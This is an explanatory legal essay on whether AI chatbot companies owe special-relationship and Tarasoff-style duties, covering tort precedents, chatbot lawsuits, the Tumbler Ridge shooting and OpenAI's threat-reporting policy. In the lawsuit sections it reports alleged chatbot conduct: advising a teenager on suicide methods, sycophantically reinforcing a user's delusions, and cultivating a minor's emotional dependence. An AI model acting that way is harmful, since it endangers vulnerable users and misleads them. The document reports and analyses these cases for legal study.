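# Objections to Holding Mass-Market AI Services to Special-Relationship Duties

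## The duty to protect and its limits for mass services, 1976 to 2024

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, and American law imposes no general duty to protect one person from another. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a "special relationship" with either person, as a hotel has with its guests or a psychotherapist with a patient. Since 2025, plaintiffs and some legal scholars have argued that companies offering AI chatbots, especially OpenAI, have such a relationship with their users and so must take reasonable steps to protect them and anyone they may hurt. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026 made the question pressing. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and decided against notifying the authorities, as Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*.

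Most objections to imposing a duty to protect on mass-market AI services predate chatbots. Judges developed them in cases about therapists, universities, websites and phones, and both the rules and the arguments from those cases carry over to AI companies.

### The no-duty rule and the therapist's exception

Under tort law, a walker who sees a stranger drowning may keep walking. If the walker had knocked the stranger into the water, the ordinary duty of care would apply, because everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others by their own conduct. Lawyers call the first case nonfeasance, a failure to prevent a risk that the defendant did not create, and the second misfeasance, the creation or worsening of a risk. Kruger (2021), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, gave the usual defenses of the no-duty rule. People should be free to choose whether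 to help a stranger, and courts would struggle to set a standard of unselfishness or to pick a defendant when fifty people might have attempted the rescue.

Kruger also warned that the traditional pair of terms misleads. A driver who fails to brake has omitted to do something, yet nobody would treat that driver as a bystander. Judges should consider whether the defendant's whole conduct created a risk. A bystander who starts a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care, and failing to do so is a separate ground of liability called negligent undertaking.

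The best-known exception for special relationships came from the same court in 1976. According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California, Berkeley hospital, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help get Poddar committed. Officers took him into custody, found him rational and released him on his promise to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then stopped any further attempt to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

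In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, Tobriner (1976) held for the majority that the parents of a woman killed by a psychiatric patient could sue his therapists for failing to warn. The duty arises when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

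Professional associations had objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to predict too much of it. Tobriner answered that the law requires only ordinary professional skill, that these therapists had predicted the killing, and that saving lives justified some needless warnings. He answered the objection that warnings betray confidences by saying that the privilege "ends where the public peril begins." Justice Mosk, concurring in part, would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predicted violence, excluding those who merely should have. That disagreement matters a good deal for a company whose software processes far more conversations than its staff will read.

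In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the court dismissed the claim against the campus police. The officers had detained Poddar and knew why, but they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff, and knowledge of a threat did not by itself create a duty to warn.

Other states followed California unevenly. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 permit therapists to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four have recognized no such duty. Tran's 2025 law review note, *Like It or Not*, cites a medical reference that lists 23 states with a duty by statute, 11 with one by court decision, 11 with a permissive rule, and six without guidance. (Those add up to 51, so the list presumably includes the District of Columbia.) The two counts differ in where "mandatory" ends, but in both, a substantial minority of states does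 not require even therapists to act. Advocates of extending the Tarasoff duty to software companies are therefore relying on a rule that has never been uniform across the United States for clinicians.

### Two duties and two steps

Arguments about AI companies often confuse two duties that the law treats separately. Section 40 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, covers the duty to protect the person with whom the defendant has the relationship, such as a hotel guest, bus passenger or pupil. The relationship must give that person a right to expect protection. Section 41 covers the duty to protect outsiders from the same person, as when a parent must restrain a dangerous child. This duty requires a relationship that gives the defendant an ability to control the dangerous person.

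*Tarasoff* is the kind of case § 41 covers, because the parents did not claim any relationship between their daughter and the therapists. A suit by the family of a chatbot user who died by suicide would rest on § 40, while a suit by the victims of a violent user would rest on § 41. An argument that succeeds under § 40 may not help under § 41.

In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court carefully distinguished a duty to protect a victim from a duty to control an attacker. Damon Thompson, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had complained for months of voices and insults that nobody else heard. Professors, deans, campus psychologists and a team that discussed troubled students every week knew about him. In October 2009 he stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory. The court held that the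 university owed Rosen, as its student, a duty to take reasonable care to protect her from foreseeable violence in class. Having found that duty, it did not decide whether the university also had a duty to control Thompson.

In reaching that result, the court described the common features of special relationships. One party depends on the other for protection, and the other has superior control over the means of providing it. The court's standard illustration is the city bus, whose passengers cannot decide who gets on and must rely on the driver to summon help or open the doors. The duty runs to a limited community, never to the public at large. Police officers, for example, have no special relationship with the residents of their district, even when they know of a danger to a particular person. The relationship also often benefits the party who bears the duty, since shops and hotels could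 not operate without customers. Commercial online services plainly have this last feature, but plaintiffs have trouble showing the others.

Finding a special relationship is only the first of two steps in California. At the second, judges consult the policy considerations known as the Rowland factors, after a 1968 case about a landowner's duties to visitors. They ask:

- how foreseeable the harm was, and how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
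- how closely the defendant's conduct connects with the injury, and how much moral blame it deserves
- whether a duty would help to prevent future harm
- what burden the duty would place on the defendant, and what it would mean for the community
- whether insurance against the risk is available, at what cost, and how widely people carry it

*Brown* settled how the special-relationship test and the Rowland factors fit together. Three young athletes whose taekwondo coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's national governing body and the United States Olympic Committee. The lower appeal court let the claim against the governing body proceed because that body registered, disciplined and eventually banned coaches. It dismissed the claim against the Olympic Committee, which could regulate the governing body but had no comparable control over the coach. The athletes argued that the Rowland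 factors could create a duty even without a special relationship. Kruger rejected this, holding that the factors can only limit a duty that already exists.

If the defendant did not create the risk that hurt the plaintiff, the plaintiff must show a special relationship or some other recognized ground for a duty, such as an undertaking. Without one, the claim fails at the first step, however foreseeable the harm was. A plaintiff who passes the first step can still lose at the second. Kruger's example is a landlord whose tenant was shot as a bystander to gang violence in a mobile-home park. Landlords have a special relationship with their tenants, but the court had refused to require them to turn away applicants they believed were gang members. Such a duty would have led landlords to discriminate by ethnicity, dress or reputation, and it probably would not have prevented the shooting. A duty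 to exclude customers on suspicion of future violence raises the same difficulty for any business.

### Websites, phones and dating services

The most cited ruling on a website's duty to its users concerns Experience Project, a social network where people posted anonymously in groups that ranged from "I like dogs" to "I Love Heroin." Wesley Greer, who was addicted to opioids, asked on the site where to buy heroin. The site emailed him when a dealer replied, and Greer died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl. His mother sued the operator, citing algorithms that recommended groups to users based on their posts. She also said the company knew or should have known about the dealer, whom police had already arrested twice.

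In *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, held that the operator owed Greer no duty (Nelson, 2019). The recommendations and notifications worked the same way whatever group a user joined, so in the court's view they had not made Greer worse off. The court also declined to create a special relationship between a website and its users, reasoning that "no website could function" if neutral help with communication created a duty of care. It separately found the operator immune under Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

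The duty analysis in *Dyroff* takes up little more than a page, and the court offered no evidence for its prediction that websites would be unable to function under such a duty. It was also a federal court interpreting California law, and the trial judge had noted in 2017 that the California Supreme Court had never decided whether a website has a special relationship with its users. The ruling depends on treating the website as "neutral." *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judges used the same idea to reject the duty that they had used to grant the immunity. A service that treats some content differently from the rest would need a different argument against the duty.

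Phone makers have won on other grounds. In *Modisette v. Apple Inc* (2018), a family sued after a driver using FaceTime on his iPhone crashed into their car on a Texas highway and killed one of the daughters. They faulted Apple for selling the phone without technology to lock drivers out of it. Because the complaint was about Apple's own design, the family did not need to show a special relationship. The California Court of Appeal still found no duty, citing two reasons from the Rowland list: the tenuous link between the design and the crash, and the burden that a duty would place on Apple and the community. A plaintiff who recasts a failure to protect as a design flaw therefore avoids the special-relationship requirement but may still lose under Rowland.

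The claims against dating and networking sites come closest to *Tarasoff*, because the operator allegedly knew about a particular dangerous person. Mary Kay Beckman met a man through Match.com who later stabbed her in her home. She said other women had complained to the company about violent attacks by the same man. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit dismissed her claim under Nevada law. According to *Failure-to-Warn Claim Against Match.com Fails* (2018), on Eric Goldman's blog, the judges found that she had not given up control over her own protection to Match.com the way a person in custody does to a guard.

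The other leading case involved Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two men posing as talent scouts used it to find women, lured them to Florida, and drugged and raped them. The site's owner, Internet Brands, had allegedly learned of the scheme from an outside source in 2010 and warned nobody. Section 230 did not bar the claim, but the trial court dismissed it in 2016 because it found no special relationship. The victim was one of at least 600,000 members, and the company knew of a threat to members in general but not to any specific member. The court added that members already took precautions, and that liability would lead websites to issue so many warnings that users would stop heeding them.

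That last worry is much stronger against a general notice than against a targeted one. A message telling members that two men posing as scouts were luring models to Florida would hardly have been lost among similar ones. But the ruling stood, and Goldman called such failure-to-warn claims a dead end for plaintiffs. Paying for an account makes little difference. Fenwick's *9th Circ Limits CDA Immunity From Failure to Warn Cases*, a law firm's commentary, notes that courts have generally refused to find a special relationship based on a paid subscription alone.

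Tran, who wants the law to change, accepts that as of 2025 no court had found a special relationship between a social media company and an injured user. She argues that judges should give weight to superior knowledge, because these companies mine their users' data and can see dangers that the users cannot. Patricia Ann Blackmon, an Ohio appeals judge, expressed a similar view in a 2020 case against Facebook, writing that the concept of duty should adapt as society does. California's police cases are a difficulty for Tran, because officers may know exactly who is in danger and from whom and still owe no duty to warn. Superior knowledge makes a harm foreseeable, which is a matter for the second step.

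### Scale, anonymity and the innkeeper

The strongest form of the objection from scale and anonymity is that mass services lack the kind of relationship *Tarasoff* presupposes. A therapist accepts patients individually, meets them and forms a professional judgment of each, whereas a mass service accepts anyone who completes a form, does not assess their mental state and may not know their name. Experience Project refused on principle to collect names, phone numbers or addresses because it believed anonymity made people more honest. The provider also cannot commit anyone to a hospital. It can close an account, but the user remains as dangerous as before and the provider can no longer observe them. Lior, who favors a narrow duty for AI companies, concedes much of the objection, noting that a therapist's caseload keeps the duty contained while an AI company holds private material from millions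 of people, and that many conversations about violence involve no identifiable victim.

The number of users is a weak objection on its own. The limited community in the UCLA case was the student body of a very large university, defined by enrollment. Account holders are a defined class in the same sense, even if there are hundreds of millions of them. Anonymity is a stronger but still partial objection. It can prevent a company from telling the police whom to look for, but the company can still refuse service or change how the service responds.

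The common reply is that the law already imposes protective duties on businesses that deal with strangers. Innkeepers, common carriers (such as bus lines and railways) and shops owe customers reasonable care without interviewing them first. Tran traces the innkeeper's duty to the guest being "peculiarly at the mercy" of the inn and its staff. When one guest injures another, however, the innkeeper is liable only if he knew or should have known that the attacker was likely to do so and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

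This reply refutes the claim that a duty to protect requires prior acquaintance. It is weaker against the point about control, because the traditional duties apply to a place and a period. The carrier controls the doors of the vehicle while the passenger is aboard, and a shop can light and patrol its premises. Even the university's duty is limited to the classroom and other activities tied to the curriculum, and the California Supreme Court excluded student behavior over which a college has no significant control. In the website cases, the injuries happened well outside any comparable zone. Greer drove to Orlando to buy the drugs, Beckman was at home, and the men from Model Mayhem attacked in Florida. An innkeeper's duty, applied unchanged to the internet, would probably have covered none of these injuries.

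The reply also works for only one of the two duties, the § 40 duty that requires hotels and bus lines to protect their guests and passengers. A chatbot user who comes to harm can invoke that comparison, but a bystander whom the user shoots must instead show under § 41 that the company was able to control the user's conduct. Closing an account looks like weak control compared with a parent's or a hospital's. The website cases never had to decide whether influence over the conversation itself should count, since the dangerous words in them came from other users.

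## Chatbots as publishers, products or confidants in the first lawsuits, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot's words come from software the company built, unlike the posts in the website cases, and judges had no obvious precedent for that. *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), by Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, set out the options early. She concentrated on duty because a judge who finds none will dismiss the case at the start, even if the plaintiff could prove carelessness, causation and damages.

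In Bambauer's account, whether a provider owes a user a duty depends on which older relationship a court thinks theirs resembles. People have little reason to trust a stranger's advice about their health and generally cannot sue over it, but they can sue a doctor who gives the same advice. If courts regard provider and user as strangers, they will treat chatbot output like a book or a social media post, and most negligence claims will fail. If they find a special relationship, as they might with a system built for medicine or law, the provider will owe the care that a professional owes a client. According to the summary by the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, *Negligent AI Speech*, Bambauer would have courts start by presuming that AI output resembles search results or mass media. But she concluded that existing duty rules could turn out too broad, too narrow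 or both.

In a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, Margot Kaminski highlighted another of Bambauer's comparisons, calling it useful but strained. Parents may be liable for negligent supervision when a precocious child wanders off and does damage. Applied to AI, that rule would have courts examine what the developer had done to find and reduce recurring harms.

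"Special relationship" has a different function here than in *Tarasoff*. Bambauer's adviser must take care in their own advice, whereas the therapists in *Tarasoff* had to protect someone else from their patient, Poddar, whatever they had said to him. A court could therefore hold a chatbot's medical answers to a doctor's standard without requiring the company to warn anybody about a dangerous user.

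### The mushroom guide

The leading authority for treating chatbots as publishers is a lawsuit over a field guide, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. In 1988 two enthusiasts relied on it to decide which wild mushrooms were safe, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. They sued G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and sold them in the United States.

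In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected every claim. Product liability makes a seller pay for a defect without proof of fault, and the judges confined it to tangible things, which may include a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. They rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes. They also declined to require a warning that the guide might be incomplete, since Putnam would have had to check the contents to know what to warn about. They feared that liability would deter people from writing about any activity that might injure a reader, such as cutting trees or keeping bees. Courts still follow this approach. Daily Journal's *Judge* (2024) covers a Los Angeles ruling that again refused to make a publisher verify its books.

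A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom causes harm the way a mistaken mushroom guide does, through a reader who believes the words and acts on them. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, Tone (2026) notes that no developer can review every output, whereas a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it.

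But Putnam neither wrote nor edited the guide, and OpenAI cannot point to a separate author who composed ChatGPT's answers. *Winter* also helps plaintiffs in some ways. The judges accepted that aeronautical charts, which are technical tools, can be products, and suggested that software that fails to yield its intended result might be too. They added that a publisher may take on a duty to check, as the magazine *Good Housekeeping* had done by examining a product and guaranteeing it with its seal.

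The largest difference is that a book has the same text for every reader, while a chatbot responds to one person over weeks or months. Tone answers that such exchanges still amount to advice from a stranger. He cites *Yania v. Bigan*, a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a flooded trench, where he drowned. The court found no duty, because an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can reject what he hears. That reasoning fits an adult's routine question, such as one about a leaking roof, much better than it fits the chatbot suits. Many of the people at the center of those suits don't meet the court's condition, including a fourteen-year-old, a sixteen-year-old and a man with delusions.

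### The First Amendment and useful answers

The publisher analogy gets much of its force from free speech doctrine. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, courts have treated a damages award for speech as state action limited by the First Amendment. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh collects rulings that rejected negligence claims over a video game blamed for a murder, a film blamed for a stabbing and a song blamed for a suicide. He also argues that negligence is too vague a standard for speech, because a jury decides afterward whether the speaker took sensible precautions, so nobody can know beforehand what is safe to publish.

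The practical objection is that companies afraid of liability would suppress lawful and useful answers. Tone expects developers to block whole subjects because they cannot inspect outputs one at a time. Answers with physical consequences would be the first to go, such as how to recognize a cavity or which chemicals will clean a bathroom. The incentives point that way, because a company earns very little from any single answer and could lose a great deal in court, while the benefit of a good answer goes mostly to the user. This is still a forecast, and neither Tone nor Volokh measures what developers have withheld. Tone does cite a tracker that had counted nearly 100 liability cases against developers by August 2026.

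Scholars disagree about whether and why the First Amendment protects AI output. Salib (2024) argues that it is not protected speech, because no one with First Amendment rights communicates through it. In his view, the model has no rights, and its makers designed it to produce ideas that they never conceived or endorsed. Volokh, writing with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, defends protection chiefly on the basis of users' interest in receiving what the model produces. Bambauer has little doubt that free speech law covers AI output, but thinks it falls far short of absolute immunity, especially when the claim is for physical injury.

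This objection applies to liability for what a chatbot outputs. A duty to warn a user's intended victim would not change that output. It might discourage users from speaking freely, but that is a separate problem.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A Florida lawsuit was an early judicial test of these arguments. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app for conversing with invented characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and came to believe he was in love with a chatbot modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists Character Technologies' core arguments for dismissal: that the First Amendment barred the suit, that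 the app was not a product, and that the company owed no duty.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* proceed. At that stage she had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a commentary on the ruling, Bambauer replies that a film studio that gives audiences exactly what they want is still engaged in speech. Bambauer also points out that Conway called the output "expression" later in the same opinion. The ruling left the constitutional question open,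 so it gives neither side's view of the First Amendment much support.

Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product liability claims over defects in the app but not over ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting mechanisms and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and a display that imitated typing.

Conway discusses duty in only about two pages, and readers can easily mistake the basis of her analysis. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell. In Florida, someone who takes custody and control of another person, as a hospital does with a confined patient, can acquire a duty to prevent self-harm. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody or control of her son. She relied instead on its control over the app, and Conway observed that Garcia had cited no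 authority for doing so.

Conway instead found a duty under *McCain v. Florida Power*, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision. It requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others to either lessen the risk or make sure that sufficient precautions protect them from it. The defendants had allegedly created a risk they could control by releasing Character.AI to the public. Because this is misfeasance, *Garcia* does not support the claim that a chatbot company has a special relationship with its users, but it does suggest that a plaintiff injured by the chatbot's own behavior may not need to show one.

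The case later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes, so the order remains one trial judge's reading of a complaint and binds no other court. The Florida test is also easier for plaintiffs to meet than California's, where a company that created a risk could still avoid the duty under the Rowland factors, as Apple did in the FaceTime case.

### Section 230 and generated text

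Websites have usually had a second defense in Section 230, but the statute fits chatbots poorly. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider," and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A drug dealer who posts on a forum is the provider of that post, but when someone asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI's system composes the answer.

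Some defenders of the industry still expect the statute to apply. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, argues that a model remixes and predicts speech and so is more like a computer service than a content provider. Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023) examined when the immunity might cover a model's output. Immunity would be most plausible where the chatbot reproduces a passage from someone else's web page, and least plausible where it composes something new, such as a message to a grieving teenager. In the suits over suicide and delusion, the disputed passages are mostly new text. Those suits depend more on duty and the First Amendment than the website cases did.

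### What the company controls

Advocates of a duty answer both the publisher and the stranger analogies by arguing that the company designs the conversation. It sets the chatbot's persona and decides what the chatbot remembers, how readily it agrees with people and what it refuses to do. A publisher has no such control over a reader's interaction with a book. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a philosophical paper, derives from this control four duties like those a trustee owes a beneficiary: loyalty, care, good faith and candor. The duty of loyalty would forbid a company from putting engagement or revenue ahead of users' welfare in its design choices.

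The company also gains from what users confide. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies collected subscription fees and large amounts of her son's personal data, which it used to hold his attention and improve its models. Its terms of service give it perpetual rights over what users write, including intimate disclosures, even after they delete their accounts, according to *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026). In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described a memory feature "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids." On this argument, a business that invites, stores and profits from confidences should not be able to deny that it has a special relationship with the users who confide in it.

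Plaintiffs in two suits against OpenAI have made this reply in court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods of suicide and offered to help draft his note. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it allegedly answered that he did not owe them survival. Ayanian (2026) explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that the Raines argue ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. On this view, OpenAI is responsible for the failure because it decides what its system refuses.

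*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in California in April 2026, concerns harm to someone other than the user. Jane Doe alleges that GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, reinforced her former boyfriend's belief that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. It allegedly rated him "level 10 in sanity" when his family urged him to get help. He also used it to produce clinical-looking reports on Doe's supposed psychological defects, which he sent to her family, friends and clients.

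Doe also alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. A human reviewer restored it the next day, although it contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion." In November Doe reported him herself. OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges including communicating bomb threats. Doe seeks damages, restrictions on what ChatGPT can generate, and an order requiring OpenAI to warn people identified as targets in its records.

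### From design to reporting

Design control is a good answer to the no-duty rule where the chatbot's own behavior did the harm. A company that worsens a user's delusion by tuning a model to agree with everyone has acted, like Kruger's driver who fails to brake, and is not a bystander. Doe also pleads negligent entrustment, the rule that makes a person liable for lending a car to someone visibly drunk. That claim also concerns OpenAI's own act, restoring access to a man it had reason to think dangerous.

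Free speech advocates dispute even this. *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that Garcia's claim restricted speech whatever she called it, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. When a family sued Netflix over a series about a teenager's suicide and blamed the recommendation algorithm, a court similarly said there would be no claim without the content. The argument is weak for design choices such as age checks and tools for reporting abuse, which have little to do with any particular message. It is persuasive for agreeableness, which is much harder to separate from content because a court can recognize a sycophantic model only by reading its answers.

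If plaintiffs win that dispute, they establish a duty to design the chatbot with care, but not a duty to report what a user says. Suppose a man types out a plan to attack his former wife, and the chatbot refuses to help and urges him to see a doctor. The design has not failed, and the company has not made him more dangerous. The company knows of a threat, but so did the campus police in *Tarasoff*, and they had no duty to warn. To require a report, the former wife would have to show under § 41 that the company's relationship with the man enabled it to control him. The company controls the chatbot, but Garcia could find no authority for treating that as control of the user.

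Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) partly connects the two duties. Under it, someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must use reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if that conduct was blameless. For example, a driver whose car breaks down across a dark road may have to warn other drivers. Where courts accept this rule, Doe could argue that GPT-4o had deepened her stalker's fixation and that OpenAI therefore owed her a warning. This duty would be considerably narrower than *Tarasoff*'s because it would cover only users whom the chatbot had made more dangerous, which is difficult to prove when the user was already ill.

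Volokh doubts most of Doe's claims because her injuries appear to be emotional, and negligence law usually requires physical harm. He thinks she might do better with a negligent defamation claim, which she did not bring, since the reports allegedly contained damaging falsehoods about her. That claim would also rest on what OpenAI's system produced and would not require a special relationship.

### Felt intimacy and legal dependence

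Special-relationship cases require reliance on the other party for protection, so a user's intimacy with a chatbot may not create the relationship any more than the company's control over design does. Sewell wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character, which is dependence only in the ordinary sense. A passenger relies on a bus driver for protection even if he dislikes him, while a devoted reader does not rely on a novelist that way. Sewell's parents took him to a therapist and confiscated his phone, so several people besides the company were trying to protect him. The strongest fact in favor of a duty is that none of them knew what he was telling the chatbot, so the company may have been the only party with the information needed to help.

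*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* bases obligations on what the provider does to cultivate expectations, which avoids the weakness of relying on one person's feelings. A financial adviser who behaves as a trusted confidant does not escape her obligations by denying the relationship in the contract. On this reasoning, a notice that the character is not real would not release a companion company either. This seems ethically right, and courts could adapt it to § 40, the duty to protect the user.

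Treating a chatbot as a confidant does little to help anyone other than its user. The obligations in both philosophical papers are owed to the user, and loyalty to someone who confides a violent thought seems at first to be a reason to keep the confidence. The *Tarasoff* court had to override the therapist's confidentiality to protect the victim. Advocates who call a chatbot a confidant to establish a duty to its user therefore make it harder to justify a duty to report that user.

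A companion app is harder to describe as a mere source of information than a general assistant, because its provider sells the attachment itself and can foresee from the start that a lonely teenager may rely on it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* treats this as a difference of degree, in which a companion requires more care and candor than a productivity tool but falls under the same duties. The lawsuits support that view. Adam Raine and Doe's former boyfriend were both using ChatGPT, a general assistant, and each allegedly came to treat it as a confidant. A duty limited to products sold as companions would not have covered either of them. Both would be covered if the duty began whenever a conversation became intimate, but the company would then have to monitor conversations to know when it applied.

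## The surveillance objection after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026

OpenAI was already monitoring conversations in June 2025, when an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but after an internal discussion the company decided not to report her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning."

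On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Six of the dead were children. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public. As of April, neither the company nor the authorities had released the conversations, so outsiders could not judge whether the reviewers had applied the threshold correctly.

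### OpenAI's reporting policy

OpenAI set that threshold itself. A policy it published in August 2025 allowed a small review team to report a case to police if it involved an "imminent threat of serious physical harm" to others, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. Citing users' privacy, the company did not report those who were a danger only to themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

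OpenAI has since loosened the test. According to O'Leary, the change began some months before the February 2026 letter, with advice from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before reviewers can treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

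OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the procedure. Software scans what users write and how they behave, and trained staff read flagged conversations in context. They pass the most serious cases on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. If the investigation shows an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to law enforcement, and it has published no other figure for these reports. It did not give countries, types of threat, outcomes or a total for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI may release more detail in early 2027, when it plans to publish the first of its six-monthly safety reports (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

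### From reasonable care to surveillance

Eugene Volokh described the underlying problem in *Tort Law vs. Privacy*, a 2014 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. Tort law can pressure businesses to gather sensitive information, watch their customers and disclose what they learn, although people usually think of it as protecting privacy. Negligence law requires reasonable precautions, and what is reasonable depends partly on cost. As surveillance gets cheaper, a business without it looks more careless. Volokh also warned that private databases can easily end up in the government's possession.

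Chatbots make this argument stronger, because software can now read every conversation for very little money. Governments have also started asking for the records. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for users' content in the second half of 2025, and the company's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. The number nearly doubled in six months, though it is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

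In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist applies the objection to Tumbler Ridge. He distinguishes rules about what a chatbot tells people from rules that make a company monitor what people tell the chatbot. A low reporting threshold for chatbots would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and harmless users could face police investigations. Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and annual totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If the standards proved too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones.

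That would let the public see how OpenAI decides, which a single quarterly total does not. But publishing the June 2025 threshold would not have brought Van Rootselaar to anyone's attention. Geist would judge the company by whether it followed its own process, which is a weak test if the process was poor.

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, doubts that AI companies can tell which users are dangerous. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he acknowledges that Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child pornography. But he argues that chatbot companies would have to predict what someone will do from fragments of language, without knowing the person's psychiatric history, criminal record or access to guns. Violent language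 can also come from people who are writing crime novels, playing violent games or venting. Under a legal duty, a company would protect itself by reporting ambiguous cases and leaving the police to sort them.

Diab points out that the police knew far more about Van Rootselaar than OpenAI did. Officers had answered several mental health calls at her home and had once seized firearms from the household, then returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. She had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Diab takes this as a reason not to blame the company, but it also supports reporting, because a report would have added the fragment OpenAI had to what the police already knew. Nobody can know whether it would have prevented the shooting.

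### False alarms at scale

A calculation with invented numbers shows why over-reporting worries critics. Suppose a service has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. Its detector catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

| Stage | Planners flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 990 | about 1 million | about 0.1% |
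| After human review | 891 | about 10,000 | about 8% |

The second row assumes that reviewers clear 99 percent of the false positives and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the real planners. If the company reported everyone left, the police would receive reports on about eleven harmless people for each dangerous one, and 109 planners would still go unreported. The detector is extremely accurate by ordinary standards, but planners are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces false positives that far outnumber them.

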